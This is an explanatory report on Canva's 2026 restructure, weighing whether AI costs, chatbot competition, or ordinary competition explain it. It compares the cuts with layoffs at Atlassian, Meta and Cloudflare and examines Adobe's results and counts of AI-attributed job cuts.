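The evidence for an effect of AI is stronger at JetBrains, which has its headquarters in Prague and makes programs for writing code. Some programmers need these programs less now that AI tools can write code directly. The company made its first loss in 2025, even though its revenue grew, and it is spending heavily on its own AI models. Sedlák's *Ruský softwarový fenomén s centrálou v Praze propouští kvůli AI* reports that JetBrains offered employees about six months' pay to leave voluntarily, and up to a year's pay to those with long service. Canva's minimum of six months is similar, although JetBrains staff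 could refuse the offer and keep their jobs, at least for the moment.

Brejlová's *Firmy v Česku už kvůli AI nenabírají, nebo rovnou propouštějí* reports that some Czech software and technology companies have dismissed junior staff because of AI and others have stopped hiring, even though they understand that the supply of juniors will run out. But FTMO, a Prague company that combines technology with financial trading, planned to hire hundreds of people and credited AI for the expansion, according to Sedlák's *Firmy v Česku propouští kvůli AI*. A former Canva engineer may find work there, but the move may be harder for a designer who spent five years on product mockups.

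Employees have begun to respond by forming trade unions, which are unusual at technology start-ups. Workers at Mews announced theirs at the end of October, shortly after the company announced its layoffs. It belongs to ICT Union, which has branches at nine technology employers in the country, including Microsoft, Red Hat and SUSE. Sedlák's *Zaměstnanci českého jednorožce založili odbory* does not list Canva among them. The Mews union wants a binding collective agreement and enough notice of layoffs and reorganisations to comment on them. Mews's founder, Richard Valtr, said he looked forward to its proposals. Vlková (2026) reported in *Chcete lepší důkaz paniky mezi ajťáky kvůli AI?*, for the business daily Hospodářské noviny, that more unions would follow.

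A union can form quickly, because under Czech law it needs only three members employed at a company to operate there. The employer must then discuss each planned dismissal with the union before giving notice, even when the cuts are too small to count as a collective redundancy. Staff without a union don't have this right. SUSE's Czech branch, with 181 people, would have had to give notice to at least 19 within 30 days to reach the collective redundancy threshold. Its union nevertheless complained that the company had not met all its legal duties, particularly on consultation.

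An employer can still close an office after consulting a union that objects, and a union in Prague would have had little influence over where a company based in Sydney puts its product teams. It could have pressed for more time, better terms for long-serving staff or more offers of relocation. Matějková (2026), in *Propouštění ve velkých technologických korporacích dopadá i na české „ajťáky“*, observed that technology companies were cutting staff in the hope that AI would let fewer people do more work, without yet knowing whether it would. If it does not, some of them will have to hire again, but a company that has closed its Prague office will probably hire elsewhere.

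## Whether the cuts are a warning for creative software

On the day Canva announced the restructure, Joe Foley argued in *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech* that the layoffs were a bad sign for the whole creative software business. The article appeared on Creative Bloq, a website for designers and other creative professionals. Foley wrote that these professionals had watched more and more businesses settle for AI "slop", meaning low-quality machine-made images, in their marketing, and that many creatives blamed Canva and Adobe for pushing AI tools into their software. Now Canva was cutting jobs too, including those of people who had helped build its product.

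Foley's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Canva and Adobe helped to make AI image generation ubiquitous by building it into popular programs.
2. The same technology lets people produce designs, and increasingly whole programs, without Canva or Adobe.
3. Canva's layoffs and Adobe's falling share price are signs that this already hurts both companies.

Foley concludes that the companies' AI push is less a bid for growth than a "desperate fight for survival", and one they might lose.

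Canva helped spread image generation. Fortune reported in April that the venture capital firm a16z had ranked it third among generative AI products on the web by monthly users, behind Google's Gemini and ahead of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The ranking may overstate the use of Canva's AI tools if it counts everyone who visits the site, including people who only edit a template.

But OpenAI and Google would have offered image generators to hundreds of millions of people even if Canva had built no AI tools, so Canva did not create the competition that Foley describes. Without those tools, it would have faced the same rivals with a weaker product. The irony is greater for any employees who built the tools and then lost their jobs.

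### Customers who turn to chatbots

The most direct evidence that customers are leaving is the August report by The Information, based on a single unnamed source, that more of Canva's users had turned to ChatGPT. The report is specific and the timing makes sense, but it didn't include the number of users. Hinchliffe gave no figures either when she described the same problem in November.

Canva's published user numbers are too old to settle the matter. Mehta (2026), in *Canva gets to $4B in revenue as LLM referral traffic rises*, reported that monthly users grew by 20% in 2025, to more than 265 million. Obrecht was still using that figure in April 2026, the month the new ChatGPT model came out. More recent figures show that revenue was still growing by about 25% a year in the second quarter. But revenue can grow while some customers leave, if enough new ones arrive or the rest pay more.

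Some of the damage would not show up as cancellations. A parent who once found Canva by searching the web for a Halloween poster may now ask ChatGPT for one, and Canva then loses the chance that the parent, or a friend who admires the poster, will subscribe later. But Canva loses no money when a subscriber makes a few posters in ChatGPT and keeps paying for Canva, and its computing bill may even fall.

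Suppose chatbots raise the share of Canva's 31.2 million paying users who cancel each year from 20% to 25%. The extra 1.56 million cancellations would cost Canva about US$200 million in annual revenue, at the average of US$128 per user. If all those users left at midyear, Canva would lose about US$100 million in 2026, less than a third of the amount by which it lowered its revenue forecast. These cancellation rates are invented, but the result suggests that even a large move to chatbots would explain only part of the slowdown so far. A drop in new sign-ups would do more harm later, as the lost subscriptions add up.

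The unexpected demand for Canva's own AI tools, which Perkins described to Osmonbekov, was so high that the company had to slow a launch. This counts against the idea that its users are drifting away.

That demand is weak evidence of what people would pay, however, because they used the tools free or within a subscription they already had. Some of the threefold increase in designs may also come from failed attempts, since a user who dislikes the first poster can ask for four more.

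### Rivals that also send Canva work

AI laboratories have begun to sell their own design products. Anthropic's Claude Design makes one-page documents, mockups and presentations from a written description, and users can then edit the text, comment on any element or adjust the spacing and colours. Anthropic says more than a million people used it in its first week (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors*). That equals only about 0.4% of Canva's monthly users. Many of the million were probably just curious, and Anthropic did not say how many had used Canva before.

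Claude Design also passes work to Canva. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Design*, lists Canva and Adobe among the programs users can export designs to. In one example on the page, a business owner asks Claude to find last year's weakest month in the accounts, plan a promotion, make the advertisements in Canva and prepare the emails in HubSpot, a marketing program.

ChatGPT has brought Canva business in the same way. EMARKETER's *Canva reframes design suite as AI-first infrastructure for brands* reports that by October 2025 people had held more than 26 million conversations with Canva inside ChatGPT. Some of those people may never have opened Canva's website, and they are a clear gain. Others may be existing customers who have moved their work into ChatGPT, and it is less clear that Canva gains from them. Once a customer starts every job in a chatbot, OpenAI or Anthropic can send the job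 to Canva, Adobe or its own image model, and Canva would then depend on its competitors for customers.

The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that Canva grew fourfold during the four years Microsoft gave away a competing template editor, Designer. The growth figure is probably for revenue, since Canva's monthly users only about tripled between late 2022 and the end of 2025. The site considers Google's newer product, Pics, a different kind of threat because it puts image generation directly into a document. People already had a good template editor when Microsoft offered them one, whereas Google is offering generated images, which are expensive for Canva to provide.

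### The "SaaS-pocalypse"

Commentators use "SaaS-pocalypse" to mean two things. When Obrecht said in April that Canva had avoided the "SaaS apocalypse", he meant the fall in software companies' share prices, which had already happened. Foley uses the term for a prediction that AI will become good enough to make specialised software redundant.

AI could take customers away from creative software by doing their design work directly in a chatbot, or by writing a replacement for the program. Foley mentions an open-source alternative to Adobe's software that its makers "vibe-coded", meaning they described what they wanted in ordinary language and had AI write the code. Foley says it works "to an extent" and that such projects will only get easier.

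A software company can also lose sales when its customers employ fewer people. Most SaaS companies charge per user. If a marketing department has ten designers and pays US$60 a month for each, the software company earns US$600 a month. If AI lets six designers do the same work, it earns US$360, even though the department likes the program as much as before. To make up the difference, the company would have to earn another US$40 a month from each remaining designer, for example by selling AI credits.

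Foley's vibe-coded alternative may be less of a threat to Adobe than it sounds, because Adobe has already withstood competition from a free professional design program. Canva made Affinity, its rival to Photoshop, free in 2025, and people downloaded it about two million times in two weeks, according to The State of AI. Adobe's revenue still rose by 13% over the following year. Professional users evidently pay for more than features. A magazine designer also needs files that the printer can open, colours that come out correctly on paper, and somebody to call when the program crashes close to a deadline.

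The best replies to the "SaaS-pocalypse" share the idea behind Sacra's *Canva Bundling Threatens Midjourney*, which argues that Canva's main strength is that millions of marketers already finish their work there. Midjourney, which specialises in AI images, still makes better pictures, but a Canva user can go from a written request to a finished advertisement without leaving the editor. On this view, Canva can use AI to take customers from Midjourney.

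Canva's templates, Brand Kit, shared folders and editable layers are well suited to making many versions of the same design. A bakery chain with 40 shops, for example, might need Christmas posters with the same logo and colours everywhere but different prices in each town. A manager would have to approve them, and somebody would want to reuse them the next year. A chatbot can produce one attractive poster in seconds, but the chain needs 40 consistent ones that several people can correct.

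AI laboratories are catching up on several of these advantages, though. Since June, Claude Design has let companies import their design systems, meaning their approved colours, fonts and components. Claude checks its work against that system before showing it to the user. Tarre reports that an administrator can approve one standard version and restrict who may edit it. Users can now change individual elements instead of getting a flat picture, and they can export the result to PowerPoint. Canva therefore has a lead in brand controls and editable output, but that lead won't protect it permanently.

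Templates may remain an advantage for longer. The State of AI notes that Google has not tried to build anything like Canva's library, and Canva pays outside creators to add to it. But people choose a template because starting from a blank page is difficult, and AI removes that difficulty too. The library may become more valuable for training models such as Canva Craft than for customers to browse.

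Contracts with companies also slow any loss of customers. A business that has trained 2,000 employees on Canva and stored its brand materials there will not leave just because one employee likes ChatGPT. But sales to businesses were running at just over US$500 million a year in early 2026, about an eighth of Canva's revenue. Most of the rest comes from individuals and small teams, who can cancel much more easily. The arguments against a "SaaS-pocalypse" are therefore stronger for large customers than for people who need one poster, the kind of customer Canva built its business on.

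### Adobe's sales and its share price

Foley's case also relies on Adobe, whose sales do not look like those of a company fighting for survival. Revenue in the quarter to 28 August 2026 was US$6.76 billion, up 13% from a year earlier, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands*. Analysts had expected US$6.70 billion on average, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Adobe beats third-quarter revenue estimates on AI product demand*.

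Adobe's subscription revenue from business professionals and consumers grew by 16%, faster than the 13% from creative and marketing professionals. If casual users were abandoning design software for chatbots, the first group should have grown more slowly. Its revenue includes Adobe Express, which competes directly with Canva, but also Acrobat, the program for PDF documents, so the growth may have little to do with design.

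Adobe's AI revenue is growing quickly from a small base. In June, Adobe (2026) reported more than US$500 million in annual recurring revenue from products it calls "AI-first", and three months later the figure had passed US$650 million. That was 2.4% of its total recurring revenue of US$27.5 billion.

The AI-first figure grew by more than 150% in a year, or about US$390 million. Adobe's quarterly revenue rose by about US$780 million over the same period, or US$3.1 billion on an annual basis. AI-first products therefore accounted for roughly an eighth of the growth. AI may have contributed more, because some people probably subscribe to Photoshop for its AI features. Nordqvist cautions that Adobe's own grouping cannot show how much of its wider growth AI caused.

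In Adobe's results, net income rose by only about 3%, to US$1.83 billion, while revenue rose by 13%. The company kept 27 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, down from almost 30 cents a year earlier. Inference costs may be part of the reason, but taxes and one-off expenses also affect net income.

Investors have been far gloomier than customers. Foley wrote that Adobe's shares had fallen by about 25% in a year and more than 60% in five years. By 1 December they were down 28.2% over 52 weeks, according to CFi.CN's *AI竞争压力下Adobe股价显著落后纳斯达克* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. It lists investors' worries as disruption by generative AI, slower growth in recurring revenue and a series of analyst downgrades.

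A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the future, so it can fall sharply before any customer leaves. In a simple model, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the return investors want minus the rate at which they expect profit to grow for ever:

price = profit ÷ (required return − expected growth)

Suppose a share will earn US$10 next year, all of which goes to shareholders, and investors want a 10% return. If they expect growth of 4% a year, they will pay US$10 ÷ 0.06, or about US$167. If worries about AI lower that expectation to 1%, they will pay US$10 ÷ 0.09, or about US$111. The price falls by a third, although the company has the same customers and will make the same profit next year.

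Something similar seems to have happened to Adobe. Its quarterly profit per share rose about 10% over the year, partly because it had fewer shares outstanding, but its share price fell 28%, so investors were paying about 35% less for each dollar of profit. Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) gives Adobe's full-year forecast as about US$24.50 a share in adjusted profit. In early December, the share price was less than ten times that amount.

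Adobe's share price also moved much faster than its business did. *Adobe Tumbles 9% on CFO Exit, Downgrades* (Moadel, 2026) reported that the shares fell by 9% on 12 June, to US$198, a day after a 6% fall. Adobe had just beaten forecasts and raised its targets, but its chief financial officer was leaving. The percentages in the Chinese report imply that the shares had recovered to nearly US$300 by the start of September and then fell back to about US$235. Revenue grew by 2% between the two quarters, so investors must have changed their minds about Adobe more often than customers changed theirs about Photoshop.

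Causes other than AI contributed to the decline. The five-year period begins in late 2021, when technology shares were close to a peak and ChatGPT did not yet exist. In the three months to December, the Nasdaq index fell by 7.8% and Adobe fell by 21.2%, so a weaker market explains part of Adobe's latest drop. Adobe's chief financial officer and the head of its creativity business left within a few months of each other, and the company named a new chief executive. Holloway (2026), in *Adobe posts record Q3 revenue, but CEO exit clouds outlook*, attributed September's dip in the shares to the change of chief executive and a soft forecast. Fair Isaac lost 58.6% of its value in 2026, even though it sells credit scores, which image generators cannot replace.

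Investors may still be right, because many customers pay for a year at a time. Someone who decided in September to stop using Photoshop might still be contributing to Adobe's revenue the following summer. Strong sales in 2026 show that customers had not left in large numbers by August, but more could leave in 2027.

### Other explanations for Canva's trouble

Ordinary competition may account for some of Canva's slowdown. More than 100 million people now use the free versions of Adobe's creative products, up more than 70% in the year to August. Adobe therefore gained at least 41 million free users in that year, while Canva gained about 44 million monthly users in 2025. The two companies may count people differently, and Adobe's figure does not show how many of these users pay. A small business that leaves Canva for Adobe Express still uses design software. CMOtech, a technology news site,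 names Adobe and Figma alongside ChatGPT as Canva's competitors.

Hinchliffe calls the combination of AI costs and competition from other AI tools a "double-whammy". Hernandez, the PitchBook analyst, emphasizes cost, and The State of AI also considers Canva's costs more important than free products from larger rivals.

If Canva's main problem is the cost of inference, cheaper AI models will let it offer its tools to everyone, and its growth should recover. If the main problem is that customers can do without Canva, cheaper models will make things worse, because a chatbot or a start-up can then make the same posters for free. Foley doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic can make a profit while Chinese companies sell similar technology for less. Such a price war would reduce one of Canva's largest new expenses but also strengthen its rivals.

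The evidence so far is mixed. Canva said in August that it had cut the cost of each task by nearly 90%, yet it announced the restructure in November, so cheaper AI alone was evidently not enough to avoid it. But three months is a short time to widen a rollout and turn free users into subscribers, so Canva's results for the first half of 2027 will be more informative.

A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described the restructure as part of an upheaval across the software industry, in which AI lets people do more without specialist programs and lets companies operate with fewer workers. Only the first change threatens Canva's sales. A company that needs fewer workers because of AI may become more profitable, and its layoffs would then be a warning to software employees rather than to software companies.

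Slashdot's *Canva To Cut Or Relocate 22% of Global Workforce* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that software companies were fighting to compete with cheaper AI rivals. Lower prices give Canva's subscribers a good reason to leave, but nearly nine in ten users pay nothing. Those users are more likely to switch because asking a chatbot is quicker than choosing and editing a template.

Software companies' more cheerful accounts also call for caution. The Information observed in August that these companies have been "at pains to flaunt" their AI products to calm investors who fear for their future. Perkins's explanation that Canva's tools were too popular is much more reassuring to an investor than hearing that customers preferred ChatGPT. Both could be true, but Canva has publicly given only the first explanation.

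This evidence supports a milder conclusion than Foley's. Canva and Adobe are both still growing, and neither has reported a large loss of customers. But the threat to simple, one-off designs is credible. The AI tools are partly a defence against it, as Obrecht more or less admitted when he said Canva had to disrupt itself before somebody else did.

### What happens to designers and illustrators

Foley's article is about companies that sell creative software and people who make a living from creative work, two groups whose interests often conflict. AI can help one group and harm the other. The table shows four choices a business might make.

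| What the business does | Software company | Designer or illustrator |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its advertisements with Canva's AI tools instead of hiring an illustrator | Gains | Loses |
| Makes them with ChatGPT instead | Loses | Loses |
| Keeps its designer, who replaces Photoshop with a free AI-written program | Loses | Gains a little |
| Keeps its designer, who buys AI credits from Adobe and works faster | Gains | Depends on how much work there is |

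In the last case, the outcome depends on how many more designs businesses order. If AI lets one designer do the work of two, businesses have to order twice as many designs to keep the same number of designers employed. People will make more designs as designs get cheaper, and the tripling among Canva AI users suggests that the increase can be large. But those users made the designs themselves, so professionals earned nothing from the extra work.

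Foley gives no figures for how much work illustrators and designers have lost, and Canva's and Adobe's results don't measure it. Adobe's revenue from creative and marketing professionals rose by 13%, which might mean that more of them were working, that each paid more, or that marketing staff without design training had subscribed. Revenue could also hold up while work declines, because a freelance illustrator who has lost half their clients may still need Photoshop for the rest.

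Canva was competing with designers long before it had AI. Only some of the work that small businesses did with it would otherwise have gone to a professional, so designers have mixed feelings about the product. Another Creative Bloq headline, about why people are "still treating Canva like a dirty little secret", suggests that a fair number of designers use it but prefer not to mention it.

Some designers also earn money from Canva by making templates for its library, so they have more reason than most illustrators to want the company to do well. But Canva trained Craft on templates made by human designers, and a customer who gets a good layout from Craft has less need for one of theirs.

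Illustrators who resent Canva would gain little from its decline, though they may see some justice in its troubles. A café owner who switches from Canva's image generator to a better one in ChatGPT is no more likely to hire an illustrator than before. Any designers Canva lays off will also be looking for the same jobs and freelance commissions as these illustrators, which may make work harder to find.

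## How Canva's cuts compare with other software layoffs

Atlassian, Meta, Cloudflare, Block and Snap all laid off staff in 2026 before Canva did. AI came up in discussions of each case, but it can lead to job losses in four different ways. It can do the employees' work. A company can spend so much on AI that it has less money left for salaries. Customers can use AI instead of the company's product. Or a company can use it as a respectable explanation for cuts it wanted to make anyway.

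### What would reveal each cause

Suppose a software company lays off 40 of the 100 people who answer customers' questions. The table shows what its records might look like a few months later in each case.

| Why 40 people lost their jobs | Questions from customers | Share answered by AI | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does their work | Unchanged | 40% | Unchanged |
| AI features in the product use up the budget | Unchanged | None | Longer |
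| Customers have left for a chatbot | Down 40% | None | Unchanged |
| The company had hired too many people and blames AI | Unchanged | Almost none | Unchanged |

If AI has replaced the staff, it should be doing a measurable part of their work, and the company shouldn't need to rehire them or pay contractors. If the company cut staff to pay for AI, payroll should fall while AI spending rises, and the cuts should include jobs that AI can't do, such as organising conferences. If customers are leaving, cancellations should rise or sign-ups fall before the layoffs, especially for products that do what chatbots do well.

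It is harder to prove that a company used AI as an excuse, because that depends on what its managers were thinking. A plan for the cuts made before the AI tools existed would be strong evidence, and a hiring spree a few years earlier would be weaker. In the example, only the share of questions that AI answers distinguishes an excuse from real replacement, and companies seldom publish that figure. The causes can also combine. A new AI support system might answer some of the questions but cost so much that the company lays off more people than the system replaces.

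### Atlassian's cuts in March 2026

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, is the closest comparison to Canva because both are Sydney companies that sell software subscriptions worldwide. In March 2026 its chief executive told employees that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs, or about 10% of its workforce.

Atlassian cut jobs mainly to "self-fund" more investment in AI and in sales to large companies, which means paying for it out of savings. It also wanted to reach lasting profitability sooner under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules. A smaller workforce helps by reducing the total cost of salaries and of shares given to staff.

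Atlassian cannot use the same savings both to fund AI and to raise its profit. If each of the 1,600 employees had cost US$150,000 a year, the cuts would save US$240 million annually. Atlassian did not say how it would divide the savings, so AI spending could account for most of the cuts or only a small part.

Atlassian was unusually direct in admitting that AI had removed some jobs. Its chief executive wrote that the company's approach was not "AI replaces people", but that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" that AI did not change the skills it needed or the number of jobs in some areas. The chief executive did not say how many jobs AI had removed or in which departments.

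Atlassian's results are evidence that customers were not abandoning it for AI. Its cloud revenue growth had accelerated to more than 25%, and the value of contracted work it had yet to deliver had risen by more than 40%. Atlassian chose which figures to mention, but a company losing many customers would have trouble producing them. Canva, by contrast, announced its restructure after growth had slowed, though both companies wanted to reorganise and move faster.

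Atlassian's minimum severance was 16 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, so an employee would need about ten years' service to match Canva's minimum of six months (about 26 weeks). The comparison is rough because Canva's six months include whatever the law requires, and Atlassian's terms were subject to consultation in some countries. Atlassian also extended healthcare for six months, compared with twelve at Canva. It paid US$1,000 towards new equipment once departing staff returned their laptops, while Canva let its departing staff keep theirs.

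Canva gave departing staff until the end of the week to say goodbye, while Atlassian's kept Slack on their phones for 6 to 12 hours. But Atlassian ended the uncertainty faster. It promised every employee an email within 20 minutes, saying either whether they were affected or that consultation was starting in their region.

### Meta and Cloudflare

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a much larger round of layoffs in April. Its head of people, Janelle Gale, wrote in a memo that the cuts would help the company run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making", as Ruwitch reported in *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). About 8,000 people lost their jobs on 20 May, and Meta closed 6,000 vacancies.

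Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was more specific at a staff meeting on 30 April. Katie Paul of Reuters, who reported on the session, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had "two major cost centers", computing and people, and that more money for one left less for the other. Zuckerberg also said the cuts were unrelated to Meta's work on AI agents that can do employees' tasks. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* puts the same distinction in its title. ("Capex" is capital expenditure, spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres.)

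Meta is therefore the clearest case of a company saying that AI spending displaced payroll. It expected capital expenditure of US$125 billion to US$145 billion in 2026, up from US$72 billion in 2025, according to *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If each employee costs an illustrative US$400,000 a year, cutting 8,000 people and 6,000 vacancies would save US$5.6 billion a year. That would cover only 8% to 11% of the increase in capital expenditure, so Meta's explanation is only partly convincing.

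The saving matters more to Meta's reported profit, because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. An extra US$60 billion of equipment that lasts five years adds US$12 billion a year to expenses, and the US$5.6 billion saving offsets nearly half of that. But Meta had just made a quarterly net profit of US$26.7 billion, with revenue up 33%. It could have afforded both the computers and the people, so Meta was choosing how much profit to protect when it cut jobs.

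Cloudflare, which protects websites and makes them load faster, laid off 20% of its staff in May while growing by more than 30% a year. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that "business is changing" and Cloudflare had to change with it. His explanation is as vague as Perkins's "new technology" and fits all four causes about equally well. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Block, a financial technology company, and Snap, which runs Snapchat, had cited AI as a reason for their layoffs.

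| Company | Date in 2026 | People | Share of staff | Stated reason | What it said about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | March | About 1,600 laid off | About 10% | To fund AI and sales, and reach profitability sooner | Changes the skills and number of jobs needed, but is not simply replacing people |
| Meta | May | About 8,000 laid off | About 10% | Efficiency, and to offset other investments | Spending on AI computing leaves less for staff |
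| Cloudflare | May | – | 20% laid off | "Business is changing" | Not named in the explanation above |
| Canva | November | 1,271 laid off, changing roles or asked to relocate | 22% | Slower growth and too much complexity | "New technology", without naming AI |

Canva's 22% can't be ranked against the other companies' percentages because it includes people who keep their jobs. Meta's 10% covers only layoffs, but the company also moved another 7,000 employees into AI work. Engadget's *Meta has reportedly laid off 8,000 employees* puts the layoffs and transfers together at around 20% of the workforce, which is the figure comparable to Canva's.

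Canva's layoff rate could be close to Atlassian's or Meta's, or well above or below them, depending on how many of its affected staff lose their jobs. At Meta, 8 in every 15 affected staff did. The same proportion at Canva would be about 680 people, or 12% of the company. Canva would match Atlassian's 10% if about 46% of its affected staff left, and would reach Cloudflare's rate only if nearly all of them did.

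### How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count of US job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American company that helps laid-off workers find jobs. US-based employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Employers cited AI for 20,992 of these, or 28%, compared with 1,265 in October.

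From January to November, US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, up 160% from the same period of 2025, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). That was 21% of all announced cuts, compared with about 5% a year earlier. The share rose partly because total cuts fell 41%, to 692,510, and more than half of that fall was in government job cuts. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

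The monthly figures are erratic because a few big announcements dominate them. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, and May and November together account for 42% of the eleven-month total. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the count as having gone flat. The article came out a day after Challenger's November report but used October's figure, and November's was more than 16 times as high.

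Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts in November, 44% fewer than a year before, so they did not cause that month's jump. Even if they blamed AI for every one of those cuts, other industries must have announced at least two thirds of the AI-attributed cuts. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that insurers and makers of consumer goods were now citing AI as well, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

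These are also planned cuts, and some will take years. The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Retirements may account for part of that reduction, so an announced job cut does not always mean a dismissal.

### Why the counts are unreliable

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger records the reasons employers give without investigating whether they are true. An employer that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway therefore raises the total attributed to AI. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told the magazine that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers on a mass scale.

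The count can also be too low, because it covers only cuts that employers announce and attribute to AI. Canva's restructure probably isn't in the AI total, since the company is headquartered in Sydney and the staff note doesn't name AI. Canva's 1,271 affected staff slightly outnumber all the cuts that US employers attributed to AI in October, so the omission would be large in a month as quiet as that one.

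The AI category mixes different causes, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to learn whether AI can do people's jobs. Andy Challenger said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for those roles. Employers can therefore cite AI when they are cutting jobs to pay for it. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), lists Atlassian with Block and Snap among companies that made large AI-related cuts, although Atlassian wrote mainly about funding investment.

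In a similar count, Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Lichtenberg notes that this figure leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. According to 中财网, Challenger's total since it began tracking AI in 2023 was 214,218 by the end of November. Without November's 20,992, it was about 193,000, some 15,000 less than Goldman's. The two counts must differ in which announcements they include, but Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman has not shown how it made its count.

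### What employment data show

Researchers can compare employment in jobs that AI can and can't do, rather than rely on employers' explanations. An August 2026 study from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, Faisal reports.

The lab had studied the same question in 2025 using records from the payroll company ADP. It compared occupations within the same firms so that it would not mistake a firm's bad year for an effect of AI. Both results could have occurred without layoffs. If a company stops recruiting graduates, its youngest age group shrinks as employees turn 26 and nobody replaces them. The Stanford figure is therefore better evidence that AI reduces hiring than that it explains cuts to existing staff like Canva's.

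Goldman instead compared whole industries and found that those using more AI had weaker growth in jobs outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. The relationship was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Weak spots included marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. But an industry that adopts AI quickly may also have over-hired or lost customers, and comparing industries cannot easily separate these causes.

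In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Challenger's count of announced job cuts attributed to AI has averaged nearly 13,000 a month in 2026. Goldman's figure is a net estimate from a model, while Challenger's ignores any jobs AI creates, so their similarity is limited evidence that either is accurate.

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against attributing the layoffs to automation alone, since there is still little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive. Wilkins cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, in which people who used AI worked 90 minutes a day longer than those who did not. This is weak evidence that AI creates work, because busy people may be more likely to use it. The finding also doesn't rule out AI replacing workers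 in a few occupations, which could happen without much change in average productivity.

Goldman's work on earlier technologies is more relevant to the timing of Canva's cuts. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). A company may know for a year or two that software could do part of a team's work, but not dismiss anyone until it needs to save money. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman therefore considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed, while sceptics reply that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

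Canva's growth slowed in 2026, even though the wider economy was not in recession. The slowdown could have prompted Canva to cut jobs that AI had already made less necessary, so the timing of the restructure is not evidence against AI having replaced workers.

Goldman found that people who lose jobs that AI can do take about five weeks longer to find another, and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). Canva's six months of pay would cover those extra weeks for many of its former staff, but Goldman sees weak employment in fields including graphic design and technology.

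### Which causes fit Canva

Of the possible causes, AI spending has the most support in Canva's own statements, but the link is less direct than at Meta. Perkins said expensive AI tasks had forced Canva to release its new tools more slowly, and the staff note linked the restructure to slower growth. Canva has not said that it cut jobs to free money for AI. Its accounts for 2026 and 2027 could help show whether it did, if they list payroll and computing costs separately.

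The staff note gives weaker support to the idea that customers are turning to AI instead of Canva. Perkins wrote that technology was changing what people expect from the products they use, but customers can expect more from Canva without leaving it. Canva has not published the cancellation and sign-up figures that would show whether many have left.

No one has tested whether AI has taken over employees' work at Canva. The best-documented case in which it may have is the dismissal of most of the company's technical writers in 2025, which involved only ten people. A list of the jobs cut in November, with the share of each job's work that AI now does, would largely answer this question.

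There is little sign that Canva used AI as an excuse, because it did not explicitly blame AI in its note to staff. Perkins may have had unstated reasons for the cuts, but only internal plans from before the slowdown could show that.
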